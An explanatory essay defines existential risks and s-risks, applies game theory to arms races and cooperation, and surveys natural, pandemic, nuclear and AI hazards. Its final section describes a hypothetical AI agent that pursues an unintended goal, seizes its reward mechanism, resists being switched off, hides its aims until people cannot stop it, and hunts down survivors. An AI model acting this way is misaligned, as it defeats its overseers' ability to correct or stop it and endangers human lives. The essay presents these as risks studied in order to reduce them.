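# Existential risks and risks of astronomical suffering: how to identify them and game-theoretic plans to reduce them

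## The two kinds of risk and the basic games

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. One example is a nuclear war that leaves no survivors. An s-risk (the "s" is for suffering) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. For example, a civilisation spread over many star systems might run its industry on vast numbers of conscious computer programs that are in pain most of the time. This example assumes that software can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

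The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the older of these ideas, existential risk, in *Existential Risks* (2002). In a note that appeared as the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'". His definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He wanted a separate category because people learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and reactor failures by experiencing them and then adjusting, which is impossible after a disaster that ends the species.

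The idea of an s-risk developed in the following decade. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argued that a civilisation that colonised space would probably multiply suffering, even if humans stayed in charge of it. The Foundational Research Institute, founded in July 2013 according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, came to focus mainly on preventing such futures. It later renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk because the old name seemed "confusing and grandiose" for a small research group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The group's article *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) credits Tomasik with having "essentially coined" the term for these risks. It objects that Bostrom's definition groups extinction with vast suffering, although many moral outlooks hold that extinction is not the worst possible outcome.

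### Why game theory enters

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a group concerned with suffering, describes its research as chiefly about how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation in interactions that involve powerful AI systems. The reason for this focus also applies to existential risk. Most of the gravest scenarios depend on several actors, each of whom may act reasonably by their own standards and still help to bring about an outcome that none of them wants. Game theory studies such situations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition of the field the possibility that the players' choices produce a result none of them intended.

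Game theory is useful for studying an arms race because each side responds to the other's decisions, whereas an asteroid does not respond to anyone's. Bostrom describes two pressures on rival states that acquire self-replicating nanotechnology. Under what he calls arms race instability, each side does better by building more weapons, whatever its rival does. Under crisis instability, each does better by striking first. These pressures can lead two governments into a war that destroys both, even if neither is reckless or cruel. Foreseeing the danger is not enough to prevent it. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

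Paying for safety is difficult for a related reason. Bostrom classes reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose that ten countries can each spend 3 on a safeguard that is worth 1 to each of the ten. A country gets back only 1 from the 3 it spends, so none of them pays, even though each would receive 10 for its 3 if they all did.

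In *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel argued that s-risks do not require anyone to want suffering. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose final goal was to create suffering, and he expected most of the danger to come from accidents and conflicts. Agents competing for the same resources may act against each other in ways that leave everyone worse off and cause great suffering, even if all of them would rather it did not exist. The center's 2016 article describes one way conflict could lead to suffering. If one faction is compassionate and its opponent is not, the opponent can extort it by threatening to create suffering, which works only because the compassionate faction cares about preventing it.

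Game theory does not help in every scenario. Daniel also imagined that the first conscious programs might be unable to tell anyone they were in pain, so their makers would keep causing it without noticing, and better bargaining between the makers would not prevent this.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome and who prefers some outcomes to others. Governments, companies and AI systems can all be players. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for what to do at every choice the player might face, and it may include a random element such as a coin toss. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by one player's own standards.

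Because payoffs are measured by each player's own standards, they need not be selfish. A player's payoff can be the number of strangers saved from malaria, and the traps described below can still arise if the other players have different goals. Payoffs also cannot be compared across players. If an outcome gives one player 5 and another player 1, that does not mean the first is five times as happy, because each number is meaningful only in comparison with the same player's other payoffs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds that for many purposes only the ranking counts, so 100, 99 and 1 describe the same preferences as 2, 1 and 0. The sizes matter when players are unsure what the others will do and have to weigh one gamble against another.

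A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. An equilibrium tends to persist once players are in it, but it is not necessarily a good outcome. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Much of the trouble with catastrophic risk comes from equilibria in which players could achieve a Pareto improvement by changing strategies together, but none has a reason to change alone.

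A *credible commitment* binds one's future conduct in a way that others have reason to believe. Two companies make one when they sign a contract, because a court will punish whichever breaks it. A promise alone is not credible if the party making it would benefit from breaking it. Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when nobody can enforce the players' prior agreements, regardless of the players' temperaments. States are often in this position because no court has the power to compel the strongest of them.

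Each of the next three games has two players, and each player has two options. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column. The numbers are illustrative and are not based on real measurements.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. In it, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each can keep silent or testify against the other, and each gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with one's accomplice, and testifying counts as defecting.

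| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, since each player would gain 2.

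The argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes, so better intelligence about the other side changes nothing. Talking does not help much either. Every player gains when the other cooperates (a defector gets 5 instead of 1), so even a player who means to defect has a motive to promise cooperation.

Arms races of the kind Bostrom describes fit this table if "defect" means building more weapons, and the ten countries with their safeguard are playing a ten-player version. Tomasik found the same structure in donations. People who want humanity to spread into space and people who fear the suffering this would cause can each donate to work against the other, and much of that money cancels out. He suggested that the two camps withdraw their opposing donations and give the sum to a project both approve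 of.

Real people do not always behave as the table predicts. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this showed nothing about a single play, since players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. Repeating the game is one way to get players to cooperate, if they can count on meeting again.

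If the game is played only once, the remedy has to change the payoffs, through an enforceable agreement or a penalty. If an inspector fines every defector more than 2, defecting brings less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector, so cooperating becomes better in both cases.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters have set out after a stag and lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which they will catch only if both do, or go after a hare, which either can catch alone. When the game is applied to catastrophic risk, hunting the stag stands for joint restraint, such as two laboratories both holding back a dangerous technology.

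| | Other restrains | Other goes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Go alone | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, neither player gains by exploiting a partner who restrains, since going alone gives 3 and joint restraint gives 4. Joint restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Both players going alone is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to restraint while the other did not would drop from 3 to 0. Both players do better under joint restraint, but the concept of equilibrium does not by itself determine which outcome they will reach.

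The outcome depends on how much the players trust each other. With the payoffs in the table, a player who believes that the other will restrain with probability *p* expects 4*p* from restraining and 3 from going alone, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above three quarters. At exactly three quarters the two options are worth the same, which gives a third equilibrium, in which each player restrains with probability three quarters. This equilibrium is fragile, because a small shift in belief moves both players to restraint or both to going alone. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is one half. The closer the payoff from going alone is to the payoff from joint restraint, the less suspicion it takes to make the players abandon a plan they both prefer.

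The remedy for a stag hunt is assurance, which players can get by talking beforehand or watching each other. Talk helps more here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who intends to go alone gets 3 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such talk can reassure the hunters, but it is doubtful that the same holds for games in general.

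### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Two nuclear powers in a crisis can be in much the same position, each hoping that the other will back down.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, 1 | -9, -9 |

Each player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other driver swerves, daring brings 5 and swerving brings 3; if the other driver dares, daring brings -9 and swerving brings 1. So there are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one player dares and the other yields. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 by daring. Neither equilibrium allows a Pareto improvement, since any change would leave the player who gets 5 with less, so the players' interests conflict over who yields.

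In another equilibrium, both players randomise. If the other player dares with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 5 − 14*q* for daring and 3 − 2*q* for swerving. These are equal when *q* is one sixth. Two players who each dare one time in six will crash once in 36 encounters on average, so after 25 independent encounters a crash is more likely than not. Players are more careful when a crash is worse. If the crash payoff is −997 instead of −9, each dares only once in 500 encounters on average. This is much less reassuring if one player misjudges the danger.

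Commitment makes Chicken dangerous. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best reply is to yield. Bostrom notes that a state can even benefit from deliberately making its own weapons or control systems riskier, so that a threat "leaves something to chance". But both players can see this advantage, and if both commit at the same moment, they get -9 each. Too small a penalty for defection can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. With a fine of 1.5, a lone defector still gets 3.5, while two defectors get -0.5 each, less than the 0 that either would get by giving in.

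The remedy is for both sides to agree on how to decide who yields before either commits itself. They could, for example, toss a coin that both can see. Each player would then get 3 on average, the same as if both always swerved. Neither would gain by disobeying the coin, because the loser would get -9 instead of 1 by not swerving, and the winner would get 3 instead of 5 by swerving.

### The order of the work

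Reducing these risks requires first deciding which outcomes count, then listing the ways they could come about and estimating how likely and how bad each one is. The next step is to identify which game the actors are in, because a plan that suits one game can fail or do harm in another. The last step is to check that the plan does not lower one of the two risks by raising the other.

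## Deciding what counts as an existential risk, an s-risk, both or neither

A war with no survivors is an existential risk on any definition. A world dictatorship is harder to classify, because that may depend on how long it lasts, how likely people are to overthrow it and how much they suffer under it. The definitions in use mostly agree about clear cases but disagree about cases like the dictatorship.

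### Existential risk as extinction or lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk comes from a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is the number of people an event affects, and intensity, which later writers call severity, is how badly it affects each of them. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects, as a life sentence in prison does. Bostrom fills the cells as follows.

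| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

A Nazi-style empire that ruled for ten years would be an endurable global harm, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such an empire could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

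He divided existential disasters into four classes, which he first called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a 2013 paper he renamed them *human extinction*, *permanent stagnation*, *flawed realisation* and *subsequent ruination*. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never develop much further, for instance because an immovable world government has stopped technological progress. In flawed realisation, civilisation reaches an advanced stage but achieves only a tiny part of the good that was possible. In subsequent ruination, an advanced civilisation arises but later irrevocably loses the things that made it valuable. Vast suffering fits most easily under flawed realisation. One of Bostrom's examples of that class is a world shaped by a single selfish ruler's preferences, which he says could be "worse than worthless".

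The 2013 paper also specified that extinction has to be "premature" and that the lost potential has to be for "desirable" development. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains the definition's wording. Extinction has to be premature because the laws of thermodynamics will end all life eventually. The definition refers to intelligent life rather than the human species because our descendants might evolve into another species, or conscious machines might succeed us, and neither would have to be a loss if the successors live well, on Earth or elsewhere. But a thriving alien civilisation would not make our extinction any less of a catastrophe.

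Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He too uses "humanity" broadly, and *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that what matters is therefore the potential of humanity or its descendants to bring about morally valuable outcomes. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the irreversible state they lock in: a world without people, a world whose civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

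### Existential risk as a loss of expected value

If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, it is hard to classify one that humanity might recover from. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the very kind of event people should try to avoid. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

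They propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime 5 and extinction 0, and that before the takeover humanity has an 80% chance of a free future and a 20% chance of extinction. The expected value is 80. A takeover that leaves a 1% chance of escape reduces it to 5.95, a loss of 93%. If the chance of escape is 30%, the expected value falls to 33.5, a loss of 58%. Greaves deliberately leaves "a large fraction" vague and thinks either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable cut-off. The takeover that leaves a 30% chance of escape is an existential catastrophe only by the 50% cut-off.

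On this account, an escape is a separate event that raises expected value, and the earlier catastrophe still counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an escape an existential eucatastrophe. They also say that if the hope of escape later disappears, this is a second catastrophe, because most of the remaining value is lost. But most of the value is lost only if life under the regime is worth next to nothing. With the numbers above, losing the 1% chance of escape lowers the expected value from 5.95 to 5, or by about 16%.

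Greaves considers three ways to make "potential" precise and accepts the one that equates it with expected value, which makes the two definitions equivalent. If potential instead means the value of the best future still possible, the regime with a 1% chance of escape has destroyed no potential, since the best future is still possible. Strictly, almost nothing ever becomes impossible on this reading, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. If potential means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, the definition excludes many of the cases that worry people, which are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act that well.

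Her own version measures the loss against extinction. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question and X for immediate, painless extinction. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)],

where E stands for expected value and α is the cut-off fraction. The left side is what the event costs, and the bracket is what extinction would cost.

Judging catastrophes by the loss of expected value, rather than by the value eventually lost, excludes some odd cases. Helping a stranger across the road might, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, lead to a dictatorship a century later, but it would be strange to call the help a catastrophe. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes power and its subjects hope to overthrow it, unaware that advanced AI has made it permanent. If they find out years later, their estimate of the future's value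 will collapse, but the takeover caused the harm. Greaves therefore asks what an event would itself change, holding fixed whatever it does not cause, a method philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Discovering the secret does not make the regime more secure, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

### What makes a risk an s-risk

In the 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel extended Bostrom's grid beyond extinction to outcomes that affect more beings and are worse for each of them. An s-risk must be both very severe and enormous in scope. He gave the example of an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a digital copy of a woman by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Her suffering is severe, but it is not an s-risk because she is the only victim. Daniel compared the severity of s-risks to that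 of factory farming, which is about as bad for each victim but on a far smaller scale.

How much suffering an s-risk must involve depends on which threshold one uses. Daniel uses an absolute threshold, by which the suffering must vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, the center's 2016 article by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses a relative threshold, by which suffering counts if it is significant compared with the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. If we expect 10^30 miserable lives in the future, an event that adds another 10^25 might pass the absolute threshold easily but fail the relative one, because it raises the expected total by only one part in 100,000.

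The relative threshold is useful for setting priorities because it picks out risks that account for a significant share of expected suffering. But a risk can stop being an s-risk merely because we come to expect more suffering from other sources. If we expect very little suffering overall, fairly small events can also qualify, unless we apply the absolute threshold as well.

Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but he allowed an exception. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters were full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. On that view, the outcome would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

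Althaus and Gloor give a more lopsided case, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones, or one for every ten billion. If an unhappy life is as bad as a happy life is good, the event removes one ten-billionth of the future's value. They conclude that it is an s-risk but not an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would be better still if the 10^25 were happy too. This conclusion depends on how one weighs the two kinds of life. If one unhappy life cancels out five billion happy ones, the event destroys half the future's value, which puts it right at the 50% cut-off for an existential catastrophe.

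A third term, hyperexistential risk, means a risk of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish write that every s-risk is arguably hyperexistential, but that it is unclear whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor's case counts against the first claim if the term applies to the future as a whole, because few people would prefer extinction to that future, even though the 10^25 who suffer in it may be worse off than dead. On the second question, if drugs kept a vast population docile and free of pain, many people would consider that condition worse than death. By their standards, the risk of it would be hyperexistential without being an s-risk.

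### Applying the definitions

One can classify a scenario by asking four questions in order.

1. Does intelligent life from Earth die out early, without successors who could live good lives? If so, the risk is existential.
2. If such life continues, does the event permanently destroy most of the expected value of its future? If so, the risk is also existential.
3. Whatever the earlier answers, does the outcome contain severe suffering far beyond all suffering on Earth so far? If so, it is an s-risk.
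4. Is the outcome as a whole worse than extinction? If so, and if its scale is astronomical, it is hyperexistential.

The question about suffering applies even after human extinction, because an AI that has killed every human might then create other beings that suffer.

| Scenario | Existential risk? | S-risk? | Where the definitions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | No | They agree, if early extinction is a great loss |
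| A pandemic kills nine in ten people, and civilisation recovers | No | No | They agree |
| A world government keeps everyone comfortable on Earth but bans new technology forever | Yes for Bostrom | No | By expected value, only if most of the value lay in futures that the ban rules out |
| A cruel dictatorship rules the Earth forever and never expands into space | Yes | Doubtful | The answer depends on how long "forever" is and whether past animal suffering counts |
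| The same dictatorship, with a 1% chance of overthrow | Yes by expected value | Doubtful | No, if potential means the best future still possible |
| An AI kills all humans and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | Yes | Yes | They agree, if simulated beings can suffer |
| Suffering digital workers fill a galaxy, with hardly any happy lives | Yes | Yes | They agree, if software can suffer |
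| 10^25 unhappy beings live among 10^35 happy ones | Arguably not | Yes | By the relative threshold, only if 10^25 is a significant share of expected suffering |
| A sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people, all dead by 2200, and history resumes | Disputed | Yes | Yes by expected value, no if the loss must be permanent |

People disagree sharply about the comfortable stagnation. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter was not sure that losing humanity's chance to colonise the galaxy should be called a catastrophe. Another replied that this was exactly what Bostrom had in mind, since a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for much of the future's expected value. On that view, losing that chance would be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people lived well for as long as the Earth is habitable.

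Whether the cruel dictatorship passes the absolute threshold depends on whether past suffering includes that of animals. If the dictatorship ruled ten billion people at a time, each living 70 years, about 140 trillion people would live under it in a million years. That is more than a thousand times as many people as have lived so far, so a dictatorship on one planet could pass the threshold if only human suffering counts. But animals have lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and counting their suffering raises the threshold so much that the dictatorship may fall short.

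Greaves devised the case of the sadist, which is deliberately unrealistic, to show that a brief episode could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. She suggests that the definition of an existential risk might also require permanence, since the disasters that people actually fear would lower the value of the whole future. That requirement would not suit the definition of an s-risk, because the suffering is just as great even if it ends in 2200.

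### How moral views change the ranking

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, giving equal amounts equal weight. Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. Moderate versions give suffering more weight than happiness, while under strict versions no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering.

Whether Daniel's divided universe is better than extinction depends on the weight given to suffering. If its happiness is 3, its suffering is 1, and a unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, the universe is worth 3 − *k*, with extinction at 0. A classical utilitarian sets *k* at 1, gets 2 and prefers this universe to extinction. At *k* = 3 the two are equally good. Someone who sets *k* at 10 gets −7 and prefers extinction. All of them agree that a universe containing only suffering would be worse than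 both, and they can agree on how many beings suffer in each case. The divided universe is therefore an s-risk even for the classical utilitarian, who may still think it worth having.

Defenders of suffering-focused views point out that misery is easier to produce than a good life. A dystopia can be repetitive and cut off from reality, whereas many people think a good life requires freedom and real relationships. They also compare creating a civilisation to having children, where parents who want a large family still have a duty to take reasonable care that no child ends up miserable. Critics find these views bleak, because most people want more from life than the absence of pain. One answer is that a reason to help people get what they want is different from a reason to create new people who will have those wants.

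People disagree about how bad human extinction would be. On a person-affecting view, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who are never born lose nothing. Greaves notes that this leaves it unclear how bad extinction would be beyond the harm to those who die. Some writers think that humans harm animals so much that our early extinction would be an improvement. Greaves expects people with such views to still want a word for disasters like a permanent totalitarian takeover.

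Greaves's formula doesn't work for someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction, because it uses extinction as the benchmark. Suppose someone values the expected future at −50 and extinction at 0, and sets α at 0.9. The loss an event must exceed to count as an existential catastrophe is then −45. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −45, so it counts. Greaves accepts that anyone who does not consider extinction bad needs a different benchmark, but leaves open what it should be. Bostrom had already noted that his class of bangs assumes that being alive is not worse than not being alive.

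Which risk to work on depends on more than how bad the outcome would be. Daniel rejected the argument that we should prevent s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. A risk also has to be reasonably likely, people have to be able to do something about it, and it matters how many are already trying.

### Objections to the definitions

Many critics object that definitions of existential risk rely on words like "desirable" and "value" without settling what they mean. One commenter complained that the expected-value definition depends entirely on "value", which is opaque. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that the definition depends heavily on that word, but reply that Bostrom's version depends on "desirable future development" in the same way. Bostrom himself gives an example of how much the meaning of "desirable" can matter. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the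 people now alive, then a smooth eighty-year transition to an advanced civilisation could count as an existential disaster, because most of those people would die before it was complete.

Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field. This approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, not by human extinction. People who do not share the values behind such a definition have little reason to accept the resulting list of risks. Greaves suggests keeping the evaluative concept for deciding what deserves study, then analysing particular events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, in more neutral terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. Both suggestions are sensible, but people would still disagree about which outcomes short of extinction belong on the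 list.

*Calamity Theory*, a book of critiques of existential risk, also challenges the grid. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* argues that genocides threaten the whole species, because those who commit them try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. That would fit Bostrom's wording about a permanent loss of potential, although he classes genocide as a local harm. He can reply that the loss must also be drastic for humanity as a whole. Whether destroying one people is that drastic again depends on what one thinks humanity's potential consists of.

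The definition of an s-risk has less of this problem, since almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, but "astronomical" has no clear boundary. Nobody has measured how much suffering there has been on Earth, and there is no agreed unit for adding a hen's pain to a human's. Greaves defends the vagueness of "a large fraction" on the grounds that the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague, and the same defence can be made for "astronomical". It works well for a galaxy of suffering workers, which would pass any plausible threshold many times over, but it doesn't help classify the dictatorship on Earth, because that depends on whether insects can suffer.

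## Listing the ways humanity could die out or lose its future

A list of disasters is more useful if it describes how each one would start, how it would spread across the world, why people would fail to recover, and what could stop it at each step. Names alone, such as "asteroid, supervolcano, nuclear war, famine", don't show that the first three would kill most of their victims through famine. They also don't show which disasters would stop short of ending humanity, or what would stop them.

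### Tracing a hazard from start to finish

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending the species. The paper classifies each hazard by how it gets through each layer.

Prevention fails for different reasons depending on how many people cause the hazard. Some hazards, such as asteroid strikes, have no human cause. A small group may cause harm without foreseeing it, by accident, or on purpose. When millions of people are involved, they may not know they are doing damage, may know but carry on because nobody gains by stopping alone, or may be at war.

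A hazard gets past response if it is enormous from the start, if a few steps each multiply the damage (one order can launch hundreds of missiles), or if many small steps add up, as in an epidemic. It gets past resilience by reaching everyone, or by destroying something that the survivors need. These are the five examples that the three authors work through:

| Hazard | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
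|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Infection spreads from person to person | People carry the virus everywhere |
| An asteroid hits the Earth | Natural causes | The damage is global at once | Dust blocks the sun and crops fail for years |
| A false alarm sets off a nuclear war | Accident | A few people can launch many weapons | Smoke blocks the sun and crops fail for years |
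| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict | A few people can launch many weapons | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
| An AI system learns much faster than expected | Lack of foresight | One advance greatly increases its power | The AI kills people so that they cannot interfere |

Nuclear war appears twice in the list because its two versions need different remedies. Better warning systems would help prevent a nuclear war started by a false alarm, but would do little to prevent one that escalates from a conventional war.

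The layers also give a simple formula. Let *c* be the probability that a hazard causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe causes extinction. The probability of extinction from that hazard is *c* × *g* × *e*. With invented values of 20%, 50% and 1%, it is 0.1%. Halving any factor halves the result, so funders should look for the factor that is easiest to halve. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and nobody can do much about it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other hazards, the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a large budget is best split among all three.

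Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) ask slightly different questions in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*: which system that people depend on would fail, how the failure would spread, and which human failings would let it happen. Their scheme is better for finding hazards that nobody has listed yet. One can pair each vital system, such as the food supply, with each means of spread, such as air currents or computer networks, and ask whether anything could make the system fail in that way. The scheme also shows where different hazards threaten the same system. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars can all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without much sunlight would help against all three.

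Both schemes were designed for disasters that kill people. Everyone may survive under a permanent dictatorship, so the last question has to become who could still reverse it, instead of who would be left alive.

### Why natural hazards rank lower

Natural events that could threaten the whole species are very rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that flood basalts, vast lava flows that probably contributed to three of the five great mass extinctions, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years. Stellar explosions close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer occur once every 250 to 500 million years. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Newer evidence suggests that the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago did not bring humans close to extinction, although scientists once thought it had.

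This long record of survival is reassuring, but our ancestors did not depend on power grids and global food supplies. An eruption they lived through might do more damage to today's civilisation.

### Engineered pandemics

The worst epidemics on record fell well short of causing human extinction. Influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population in 1918. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate cited in a review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. The review found no credible account of how a natural disease could do both.

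Engineering might remove some of these limits. A designer could in principle combine traits that do not occur together in nature, and advances in biology are reducing the money and expertise this takes. The review describes two scenarios that could bring down civilisation. In one, a fast-moving disease keeps so many people from work that food, water, power and policing fail. In the other, an infection without early symptoms reaches most of humanity before anyone notices. The second is especially dangerous because it defeats the response layer, which depends on early detection.

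The last step is the least likely, because the disease would still have to reach submarine crews, remote islands and peoples who have almost no contact with outsiders. Governments could isolate more people by building self-sufficient shelters, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note an argument that shelters would add little to the isolation that already exists.

Isolation might fail against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them, fearing that the bacteria would escape predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. An island can turn away infected travellers, but it would have much more trouble keeping out an organism that spreads through the wild and attacks crops.

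### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

The blast and radiation from a nuclear war would not reach everyone, so whether it could cause extinction depends mostly on how it changes the climate. Burning cities and oilfields would send smoke into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Crops would fail over much of the world, and famine would kill far more people than the weapons had.

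Climate modellers disagree about how bad this would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Reisner and colleagues predicted that there would be less soot and that it would spread less widely, so the effects would be milder. Even the worse estimate leaves up to 3 billion people alive, so the disagreement matters less for extinction than for the number of deaths.

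Those survivors could probably feed themselves somewhere. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand seven kinds of catastrophe. No place was resilient against all of them, but Australia was resilient against the widest range. Islands that grow their own food and have good governments also do well, though according to the study even Australia would need continued trade and cooperation.

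For nuclear war to be an existential catastrophe, civilisation would have to collapse and never recover. It is unclear how likely this is. The survivors would still have libraries, tools and people with technical training, which our ancestors lacked when they built the first civilisations. But they might be too weak to cope with the next disaster, such as an asteroid that a richer world could have deflected. The case that nuclear war would leave humanity vulnerable to other hazards is stronger than the case that it would cause extinction directly.

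### Losing control of AI in a single event

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* version, very capable AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the *accumulative* version, smaller disruptions wear down society until something sets off an irreversible collapse.

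The decisive version usually begins with an AI agent, a system that plans and acts by itself, pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. The makers may specify the goal badly, so that the system achieves the goal as written but not as they meant it. Even if they specify it well, the system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour during testing. The system may also take control of the mechanism that rewards it. Competition makes all of these more likely, because developers in a hurry take less care.

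An agent with a wrong goal can come into conflict with people even if it does not hate them. It can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running and has more resources, and people who might switch it off are an obstacle to both. A sufficiently capable agent might hide its aims until people could no longer stop it, in which case both prevention and response would fail.

This scenario differs in its last link, because an AI, unlike a virus, could search for the people it had missed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to reach everyone can anticipate survivors' plans and counter them. Shelters and remote islands therefore offer much less protection against an AI than against a pandemic. A permanent loss of human control could also be an existential catastrophe, even if the AI did not kill everyone.

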